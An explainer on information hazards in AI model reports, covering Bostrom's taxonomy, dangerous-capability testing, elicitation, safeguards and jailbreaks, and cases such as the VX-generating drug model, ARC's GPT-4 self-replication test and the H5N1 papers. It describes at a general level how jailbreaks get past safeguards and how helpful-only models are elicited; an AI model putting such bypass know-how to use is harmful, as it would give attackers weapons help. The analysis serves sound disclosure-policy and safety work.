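# Information hazards in disclosing dangerous AI capabilities

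## What is an information hazard in AI?

An information hazard is the risk of harm from spreading true information. Before releasing a large AI model, developers usually test it for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They publish some of the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. This creates an information hazard because attackers can read these reports as easily as regulators can.

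Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives expert help with a dangerous laboratory task. In its model report, the developer could say only that the model raises biological concerns. It could also add a score, name the task, explain how it got the model to perform so well, or publish the whole conversation. Each added detail gives outside scientists more to check, but also gives would-be weapon-makers more to use. If the developer leaves the finding out, buyers, governments and the public have to take its word that the model is fit for release.

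Anthropic faced a real version of this choice in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports the company's judgement that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also reports that the model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221.

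### Bostrom's definition

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined it as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, such as a report that wrongly calls a model harmless, even though such an error could get people hurt. Because it includes potential spread, a folder of test transcripts on a company's server is already a hazard if somebody might steal or leak it.

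Bostrom catalogued ways that knowledge can do harm. He did not estimate how common or serious these harms are or how they compare with the benefits, and he did not argue that publishing hazardous information is wrong on balance. In many cases, he wrote, "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in finding and spreading it. He also wrote that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. But he thought that misuse of some future scientific findings could cause catastrophe, and he left open whether selective restraint or an almost unconditional commitment to free inquiry is the better policy. Calling a test result an information hazard therefore identifies a risk of harm, but deciding whether to publish it requires a separate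 argument.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom classified hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Four of his six forms bear directly on model reports.

A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and he noted that the 1918 influenza virus genome was already in the public domain. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works shows other teams that the effort can succeed. A bare statement that a model can perform some dangerous task is also an idea hazard.

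An attention hazard arises when someone points people to a dangerous possibility, even one already public. Attackers have many ways to do harm, and experts who single out the most potent ones shorten the search for a good option. In Bostrom's example, a public debate that concentrates on defence against viral attacks may suggest to an adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives. The fact that information is already on the internet therefore does not fully justify publishing it. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention, as when Peter Wright's *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

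A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate. One firm may copy how a rival organises its work, and a person may pick up habits from a bad role model without noticing. The nearest equivalent in a model report is probably a complete working procedure for a test, which another group could follow without knowing the reason for each step.

### Enemies and competitors

Bostrom also classified hazards by their effects, and two of his categories are easy to confuse. An enemy hazard is information that strengthens an adversary and so increases the threat he poses. A competitiveness hazard is information that strengthens a rival who means no harm, as when another job applicant knows more and gets the job. Loss of intellectual property is a special case of competitiveness hazard.

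AI developers withhold information for security and commercial reasons, sometimes for both at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, recommends keeping private the specific training data that makes a model better at a biology test, citing misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes the security problem that transparency may reveal vulnerabilities from the trade-secret problem that it may compromise competitive advantage.

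The readers a developer wants to exclude can help show whether it is withholding information to prevent misuse or to protect its competitive position. A developer worried about misuse may accept a rival laboratory with good security as a reader, and the Frontier Model Forum counts other developers among the trusted networks with which a company might share sensitive findings. A developer worried about competition would want to keep the information from that rival, but could probably share it with a government scientist bound to confidentiality. Tests finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability should also weaken the misuse reason, but need not affect the competitive one.

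*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a comparison of how much AI companies disclose, found that companies reveal less about risks than about capabilities. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well their protective measures work. Caution about misuse would produce this pattern, but so would marketing, since good capability results help to sell a model, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive dominates. Some worry that openness about security practices undermines them, but according to the index, companies could meet its standard with little or no loss of security.

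### How developers test for dangerous abilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. It may be a fixed set of questions, a red-teaming exercise in which specialists probe the model for harmful uses, or a trial with human participants. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such evaluations, distinguishes them from generic safety testing and starts from the premise that defining a dangerous capability requires a threat model.

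A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and which AI abilities would help them. In one threat model from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to gain access to known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In another, better-resourced teams, perhaps with expert backing, develop novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. By September, the company's threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, though it treated the model as past the threshold for known weapons. Whether a model counts as dangerous therefore depends on the threat model as well as the test results.

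The virology score in Anthropic's report establishes little on its own. It comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and about working out why an experiment has failed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers results on a text-only part of the same test, explains that a high score is evidence of practical knowledge. The score does not show that the model would agree to help a criminal, that anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory, or that users perform better with the model's advice. Low scores are also limited evidence, because current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

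A model can fail a test because testers did not draw out its best performance. The methods for doing this are called elicitation. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists careful prompt wording, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and software tools. The assessors gave the developer only 50% on this point because it had not shown that its efforts would match those of a real attacker. Anthropic did much of its weapons testing on a "helpful-only" version of the model, an earlier one without training to refuse harmful requests. Refusals would have lowered the scores, and even this version occasionally refused. Elicitation methods can also be hazardous information, and the *Singapore Consensus* notes that techniques for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

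Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a harmless stand-in for it, with a model than without it. In the simplest case it is a subtraction:

uplift = performance with the model − performance without it

In an invented example, if 45% of novices completed a stand-in task with a model and 30% completed it with only an internet search, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The result depends on the choice of baseline and can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

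Developers also use the word "uplift" more loosely. Anthropic asked specialists to rate uplift on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. These ratings are informed opinions about the model's usefulness and do not measure a difference between people who had the model and people who did not. The wide disagreement among the chemistry experts suggests reading the ratings with some care.

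A safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from a model. Some safeguards are built into the model through training, so that it refuses certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as classifiers, which are programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues defines jailbreaking in its glossary as writing prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Tests on a model without safeguards show what it could do for a user who had found a perfect jailbreak, while tests with the safeguards in place come closer to showing what an ordinary user would get.

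### What a developer can disclose

The developer with the dangerous laboratory result has at least seven separate things it might publish, each of them in outline or in full.

| Item | What Anthropic published in September 2026 | The same item in full detail |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | The model could help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon | The exact task and the steps where the model helped |
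| Its level | 0.58 on the virology test; median uplift rating of 2 out of 4 from biology experts | Results for every question and every reviewer |
| Test method | Types of test, outside partners, rating scales | All questions, tasks and answer keys |
| Elicitation method | A helpful-only version with extended thinking, web search and research tools | The prompts, software and training behind the best result |
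| Sample answers | Reviewers' accounts of typical errors, such as scaling mistakes by an order of magnitude | Complete transcripts |
| Design of safeguards | Real-time classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report flaws | The rules and thresholds that trigger a block |
| Known weaknesses of safeguards | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 | Working jailbreaks |

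A single disclosure can reveal several kinds of hazardous information. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), detailed test transcripts might reveal information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in safeguards, and methods of scaffolding, which is extra software that helps a model carry out a task. A developer that publishes one transcript as a sample answer may therefore also reveal its elicitation method.

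Some developers have published far less than Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' disclosures, covers Meta's report on its Llama 4 models. Meta stated that it had run expert-designed evaluations of whether Llama 4 could make malicious actors meaningfully more capable of attacks with such weapons. It gave no details of the methods or their scope, so readers cannot judge the quality of the evaluations.

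### Publishing about a model and releasing it

Releasing a model, which lets other people use, study or modify it, is a separate decision from publishing what the model can do and how the developer knows.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not making generally available. Tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The company gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) is also public and describes a biology model that only qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners at trusted organisations may use. Meta did roughly the opposite with Llama 4, offering the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run) for download but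 telling the public little about its weapons-related tests of the model.

The danger of publishing a detail depends partly on who can use the model. A jailbreak for a model that only a few vetted laboratories can use is of little use to an outsider, unless access widens or the jailbreak also works on another model. Restricting access does much less to reduce an idea hazard, because once a developer has announced that AI can do a dangerous task, anyone with a comparable model has a reason to try the task on that model.

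## How can a safety report help an attacker?

A model report can help an attacker by narrowing the search for a way to do harm, showing that something can be done, naming the model that is easiest to misuse, explaining how to get more out of a model, or revealing what a safeguard does not cover. These routes help different people, and none supplies everything an attack needs. There is little public evidence that attackers have benefited in these ways. The best-documented cases involve a terrorist group's private correspondence, a drug company's experiment and an open-source software project, and only the last began with a model report.

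### Narrowing the search

An attacker who wants to kill many people but has no fixed plan gains most from learning which possibilities experts fear. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, described something like this in a message of 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of the group's military committee. He wrote that biological weapons were extremely dangerous, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, in his account, by warning again and again how simple they were to make from common materials.

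The message comes from two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul from a seller who said they were stolen from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program*. It is better evidence of cause than most, because a decision-maker was explaining himself in private a month before the programme began. But it is a single remark, and al-Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax spores could kill half of Washington.

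Al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction has other possible explanations. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced it to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Al-Qaeda's structure in the early 1990s also included a committee for such weapons. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, al-Zawahiri ran the anthrax project in parallel with efforts to acquire a nuclear capability, probably as another way to achieve the same effect. The warnings therefore probably did not create the group's wish for such weapons, though they may well have steered it towards biology.

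Al-Qaeda knew what to look for but made little progress towards a biological weapon. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist was the fastest and cheapest way forward. His microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, reported that he could obtain neither a dangerous strain of anthrax nor the vaccines, and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory when the US-led coalition intervened in Afghanistan in October 2001. A US commission later concluded that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first estimated, but the Combating Terrorism Center article describes no usable weapon.

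The warnings also seem to have been partly wrong. Large-scale production was difficult even for military programmes, and the well-funded Aum Shinrikyo acquired only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. The exaggerated claim that biological weapons are easy to make still drew attention, although it was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because it was false. A developer that overstates its model's danger, whether out of caution or for publicity, could presumably have the same effect.

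The equivalent of Cohen's bag of sugar in a model report would be a named task or a named field of biology in which the model did alarmingly well. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that evaluators may sometimes keep even the sub-field private for this reason.

### Showing that something is possible

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) describes an experiment done for a conference talk. A Swiss government laboratory had asked Ekins's company to speak about how its technology might be misused. The company's software proposes new molecules and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the team made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted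 to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

The authors published the idea but withheld the molecules and the details of the method, which they made available during peer review. The editor and reviewers then cut more details. Soon after publication, Ekins wrote in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that people had emailed to ask for the molecules and that the company would never share them.

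A demonstration like this mainly helps people who could repeat it, in this case people with some skill in computational chemistry, since the data were public and the software resembled open-source programs. They would get a list of predictions. Urbina's team made and tested none of the new molecules, and did not check whether anyone could manufacture them. Outside experts disagreed about how useful such a list would be. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that the ease of generating candidates could still speed up making lethal weapons.

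The case is good evidence that a demonstration attracts interest. Besides the emails, Ekins later listed a telephone call from the FBI, talks to several governments and coverage in more than a dozen news outlets. None of these accounts mentions anyone using the idea to make a weapon, so the case is not evidence of harm. Ekins seems undecided about the paper. He credited it with increasing engagement on misuse, then asked whether it should have happened at all.

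### Passing on a method

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023 reported that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. A two-sentence footnote explained that ARC had put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a little money and a cloud computer, could earn more money and set up more copies. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at this.

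Later that month Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program in which a language model breaks a goal into smaller tasks and works through them. ARC Evals, the team that ran the tests described in the system card (now called METR), cited a written exchange in which Richards said that description had inspired him. The evidence of influence is fairly strong, because the dates fit, Auto-GPT's design resembles that of the tests, and ARC Evals had little reason to invent a story that reflected badly on its own work.

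It is unclear whether the footnote made much difference. ARC Evals thought a project like Auto-GPT would probably have emerged soon anyway, partly because LangChain, another toolkit for building on language models, had developed independently and earlier. This view suits ARC Evals, which ran the tests, but LangChain's earlier development does support it.

Richards was not an attacker, and the best-known attempt to misuse his program, in which a user gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, failed. Still, two sentences were enough to pass on a method, even though the test result reported with them was reassuring. Some experts argue that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because there is then no such ability to expose. Auto-GPT is a reason for some caution about this argument, since a method that fails with one model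 may work with its successor.

Elicitation methods mostly help people who can already program and have access to a capable model. They cannot draw out an ability that the model does not have. Experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum disagreed about publishing these methods, and many favoured full disclosure. As a compromise, the Forum suggested that developers might publish the number of hours they spent improving the model's performance, or a general principle such as giving it tools, and share further detail only with trusted readers.

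### Weak models and gaps in safeguards

A report that compares several models can show an attacker, even one with no technical skill, which model answers dangerous questions well and rarely refuses. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models. It makes an exception for models that are already public, reasoning that outside security experts can then help reduce the risk. Such help probably works better for a model that runs on its developer's servers than for one that people have downloaded, since nobody can recall the copies.

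Disclosing a gap in a safeguard can help an even wider range of people, because exploiting it may take no skill. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs if the user wrote the request in a particular code, a flaw discovered only after release. A description of such a flaw is itself a working jailbreak, so there is no further detail to withhold. The description stops being useful to attackers once the developer fixes the flaw.

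A safety report can also reveal a gap in safeguards outside the model. In one test for the GPT-4 report, a specialist used the model with other software to find and order a chemical related to a leukaemia drug. The supplier had a check on buyers, but the chemical still reached the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why. An attacker could not have learned that the order got through by questioning the model.

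An attacker can get good information from a model that answers harmful requests. OpenAI described information as only one of the things needed to make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences often make hard to get.

### What would the attacker have known anyway?

The harm that a report does depends on what would have happened without it. The comparison has the same form as uplift, with the report in place of the model:

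added risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

The risk that would exist without publication is hard to estimate because it depends on what an attacker could find in a library or with a search engine, what he could learn from a model, and what somebody else would soon publish or invent. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, called "what would people counterfactually try anyway?" a key question. The commenter argued that if users are about to build something like ChaosGPT, trying it first under controlled conditions is plainly an improvement, but building a better version than users would have tried, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what people will try, so some cases are unclear.

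All three cases look less serious under this test. Al-Qaeda could have learned about unconventional weapons from the Tokyo attack, and Auto-GPT probably appeared only somewhat earlier than a similar program would have. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected to Urbina's paper, arguing that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. The objection seems right about the molecules, because an attacker who could make a new nerve agent could probably make an existing one.

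A safety report may give attackers an idea they have not had. Urbina and his co-authors wrote that misusing their software had never occurred to them before the invitation, although they had spent decades using computers to develop drugs. If specialists can overlook an idea that looks obvious afterwards, a developer should not assume that attackers have already had it.

The test is also easy to abuse, since any author can say that someone else would have published the same thing. The commenter on Christiano's essay had a similar worry, that every major laboratory would build something dangerous because it expected the others to. The formula counts only the help a report gives attackers, whereas *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends considering how much new information would help good actors as well as bad ones.

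### "It is already public"

OpenAI relied on a version of the counterfactual argument in its GPT-4 report. The report included a sample answer that named a public database containing genetic data on anthrax toxins, and noted that the information was available online and not specific enough to recreate anything dangerous. The defence seems sound for this example, because anthrax had been a familiar threat for decades and one more mention could hardly make it more prominent.

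A safety report can help an attacker even when the information in it is already public, because it can save them the time needed to find it. For OpenAI's report on GPT-4, testers put a set of questions to both the model and ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved them several hours. OpenAI concluded that one of the main risks was the model's ability to produce information that is public but difficult to find. If a model adds risk by saving an attacker those hours, so does a report that prints the answer.

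Bostrom's concept of attention hazards also applies to reports that repeat only public information, because an expert's selection shows an attacker which information is important. This could help him a lot if the report cites a forgotten paper, but little if it repeats a well-known concern. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a 2018 article, omits citations from one passage for this reason. It argues that each link to a public hazard may seem nearly harmless, but that together the links make dangerous details accessible to everyone.

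### When silence attracts interest

Bostrom argued that concealing an idea can also backfire, because an enemy who notices may take the concealment as a sign that the idea is worth exploring. His main example is the book *Spycatcher*, which curious readers could buy. Ekins, by contrast, gave nothing to the curious people who emailed him. Suppression probably does the most damage when it draws attention to something people can still get elsewhere.

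Omissions from a model report can also reveal information. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines, whether to publish some details depends on the result. For example, evaluators normally name the models they tested, but should withhold a name if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Someone who reads these reports regularly could therefore treat a missing detail as a sign of a dangerous finding.

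Suppose one report in five contains a dangerous finding, and the developer leaves out the name of the task in 90% of those reports and in 10% of the rest. A reader who notices the missing name should raise his estimate of the chance of a dangerous finding from 20% to about 69%. If the developer always left the name out, a reader would learn nothing from its absence, but honest readers would lose the name even when the report contained no dangerous finding.

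When a report withholds a dangerous finding, readers can sometimes guess that the finding exists. This is a reason to withhold consistently, but only a weak reason to publish the detail, because guessing that a finding exists gives a reader much less than the finding itself would.

### Models that can fill in the gaps

The three cases date from a time when models were much less able to fill in what a report left out. In 2023 GPT-4's answers about weapons were often too vague to use, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping develop virology laboratory protocols and are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Partial information that was too vague to help an attacker in 2023 may now be enough if a model can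 supply the rest.

On the other hand, an attacker with such a model may not need the fragment, because he can ask the model directly. Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of information. General scientific facts in a report are less useful to him than they used to be, if he has a model that will answer. Hints about what to ask should remain more useful, though he can also ask a model for ideas. Facts about a model's weaknesses are probably the most useful. Developers test the finished safeguards after most of the training is over, so the model's training data is unlikely to include the results.

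Gap-filling also seems more worrying for cyberattacks than for biology. A hint about where a software flaw lies may be enough for a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself, and the whole attack takes place on computers. Someone with excellent instructions for making a biological weapon would still face the shortages of strains, equipment and skilled people that held up al-Qaeda.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. One way would be to give people a harmless stand-in task and divide them into four groups, which would receive a safety report, a model, both or neither. The result to look for would be:

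interaction = (score with both − score with model only) − (score with report only − score with neither)

A positive number would mean that having a model makes the report more useful to an attacker, and a negative number would mean that the model largely replaces the report. The result could change between model generations, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment.

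## When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Safety reports can also help defenders, since a description of a flaw can show a software company what to repair, and a warning about a virus can show a health agency what to look for. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when this help outweighs the help to attackers. They borrowed the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to a single piece of knowledge.

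Their balance covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and the public's ability to hold laboratories to account, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### What each side gains

Shevlane and Dafoe also start from what an attacker would have learned without the publication, either independently or from other attackers. But they say researchers should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same result, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The rule seems a little too strict, since another group sometimes is about to publish, but it removes the easiest excuse for publishing.

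Publication helps an attacker only if he can use the finding. Some publications contain everything he needs, while others supply one small part of an expensive project. Knowledge meant for defence can also help him, since a detector's design may show him how to evade it.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and trained model weights help those who could not afford the training. Capable AI models have probably shifted the zone since 2020, because they help unskilled people apply a finding and skilled people reach it without the publication.

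Like attackers, defenders may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Publication can give them an insight they need to build a defence, or warn them of a threat. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about the one published, but it adds little if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. Large technology companies may gain least, since they may find the result themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe thought Facebook, with its many AI researchers, was among the defenders most likely to do so.

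Defenders then need a fix, and fields differ greatly in whether one exists and how quickly it spreads. These examples come from Shevlane and Dafoe:

| Finding | Is there a good fix? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (2003) | Only replacing the lock system with one that has no master key | Building by building |
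| A method for making a new virus | Sometimes a vaccine, though there is none for HIV | Through health services, person by person |
| Uranium enrichment, in the 1960s | No adequate protection against a nuclear bomb | There is nothing to spread |
| Imitating a chief executive's voice to commit fraud | Distrusting familiar voices, or screening calls | Changing the habits of everyone who uses a telephone |

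The nuclear example favors attackers the most. Learning how to design a centrifuge brings a country closer to having a bomb but does not help it build better bunkers.

### Why software is a special case

People who find software flaws usually publish them, after giving the software's maker time to prepare a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this often improves security. Software has a constant supply of flaws that attackers can find for themselves, and a patch can remove a flaw completely and reach most users over the internet.

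Shevlane and Dafoe object to AI researchers borrowing computer security's conclusion that publication helps defenders without checking that the same conditions hold. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. People treat a familiar voice as proof of identity because it is usually reliable, and criminals took advantage of this by imitating a chief executive over the telephone. Warning everyone to distrust voices would make millions of honest calls harder. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

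The master-key case shows how disclosure norms can clash. The researcher who published the flaw came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal. Locksmiths, who knew how hard the locks would be to replace, accused him of irresponsibility.

Shevlane and Dafoe were thinking mainly of misuse such as fake text and cloned voices. Developers' model reports now cover a wider range of dangers, and the warning applies to some more than others. A jailbreak for a model that runs on its developer's servers is fairly close to a software flaw, because the developer can change the safeguard for every user at once. A finding that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen is closer to the virus example, because the developer can restrict its own model but cannot protect people from a pathogen made with another model.

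### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have an older argument against relying on secrecy. In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a system for encoding messages should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

The security of an encryption system should depend on keeping the key secret, not the design, because a design is hard to hide and expensive to replace. Many people build, handle and use an encryption machine, and any of them may lose one or talk about it. A key is short, and its owner can change it quickly. Designers should therefore assume that attackers know the design. This does not imply that publishing every design makes it safer, although outside experts may find flaws in a published one.

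Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system should stay secure even if attackers know everything about it except a secret key. AI developers can follow it with some of their safeguards. A classifier that blocks requests about weapons should still work when attackers know it exists and roughly how the developer trained it. But the classifier has nothing quite like a key. An attacker who learns exactly which wording gets past it needs no other secret, and the developer has to retrain or adjust the classifier to stop them. The principle helps even less with biology, because the human immune system wasn't designed to withstand well-informed attackers and can't be replaced.

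*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* applies a lesson from computer security to AI and concludes that "security through obscurity" will not work. The report would allow general details of a risk to be public, especially if other models have already shown the same risk, but it recommends that people who find a specific vulnerability first warn those who can fix it.

This seems right for a jailbreak that affects one hosted model. It is harder to apply when a jailbreak works on many models, which the California paper says is often the case. The finder must then warn several developers, and the slowest may take months. If one of the models has downloadable weights, nobody can repair the copies people already have. For a biological weakness, it may be years before anyone can produce a remedy.

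In the last two cases, secrecy may be the only protection available for a long time. It is poor protection, since someone else may make the same discovery, but it can still delay an attack. The California report argues persuasively that developers should not rely on secrecy instead of repairing a flaw. Experience in computer security gives much less reason to publish a flaw that nobody can repair.

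### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the time needed for a remedy. All the numbers here are invented.

expected harm = weeks until a remedy × expected attacks per week × harm per attack

Suppose each attack does 1,000 units of harm, and publishing a flaw raises the expected number of attacks from 0.001 to 0.01 a week. A researcher discovers a flaw in the safeguards of a hosted model. The developer will take a year to find and fix it if she says nothing, but only two weeks to fix it if she publishes.

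A researcher discovers a biological weakness, such as a gap in people's immunity to a certain virus. Scientists would take six years to develop and distribute a remedy if he said nothing, but four if he published, because more of them would work on the problem.

| Weakness | Choice | Weeks until a remedy | Expected attacks per week | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard flaw | Keep secret | 52 | 0.001 | 52 |
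| Safeguard flaw | Publish | 2 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Biological weakness | Keep secret | 312 | 0.001 | 312 |
| Biological weakness | Publish | 208 | 0.01 | 2,080 |

Publication reduces the expected harm from the safeguard flaw by more than half, but makes the expected harm from the biological weakness nearly seven times as large. The attack rates and the harm per attack are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the time to a remedy. Publication makes attacks ten times as frequent in both cases, but it shortens the period of danger by a factor of 26 for the safeguard flaw and only 1.5 for the biological weakness.

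On these assumptions, publication reduces harm only if it shortens the period of danger by a larger factor than it raises the attack rate. The biological researcher should publish if doing so would bring a remedy within about 31 weeks, or if it would raise the attack rate by less than half, perhaps because most capable attackers already knew of the weakness. The harm per attack affects how much the choice matters, but not which choice is better.

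Among other things, the calculation ignores that attacks may cluster in the first days after publication and that a patch does nothing for users who fail to install it. It also omits a third option, telling only the people who can produce the remedy. If they worked just as fast and nobody leaked the information, the expected harm would fall to 2 for the safeguard flaw and 208 for the biological weakness, the lowest of the three options in both cases. The researcher may need to contact only the developer about a safeguard flaw, but would have to reach scientists and health officials in many countries about a biological weakness. The US government tried and failed to arrange this in 2012.

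### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for flu in humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those with a known infection had died. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *One Study, Two Paths* that this figure misses infected people who never saw a doctor. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel with no power to stop publication, to review the papers.

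In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Members explained their reasoning in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the world should know that H5N1 might become able to spread between mammals, so that people could prepare, but they feared that the details would help a person, organisation or government to make such a virus.

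Flu researchers and health officials still needed the redacted details, for example to recognise dangerous mutations in viruses taken from birds. The government said it was setting up secure access for people with a legitimate need. The journal Science agreed to the redactions on condition that the government produced a written plan to give the missing material to all responsible scientists who asked for it.

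No system existed for sharing the details confidentially with selected recipients, and the officials and scientists who discussed one could not agree on how to run it. In February 2012, the 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva asked who would qualify for access, who would decide, and how to keep the details confidential while sending them to laboratories around the world. Kenneth Berns, a member of the US board, later told Holtcamp that no agency had been willing to take on the job.

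Some of those in Geneva also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing.

Export control law made it even harder to share the papers with the scientists whom the board wanted to have them. The law restricts the transfer of information that could help someone make weapons, but it normally exempts basic research that scientists share openly. According to NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), the two teams lost this exemption when they agreed to limit who could read their papers, and could then no longer freely discuss the work with colleagues abroad. When the board met again in March, foreign experts needed special export licences to read the new versions and had to hand back their paper copies afterwards.

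The Geneva participants concluded that redacting these two papers was not workable, given the urgent public health need. Most preferred full publication. *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, names two who did not support it: Paul Keim, the US board's chairman, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute for infectious diseases.

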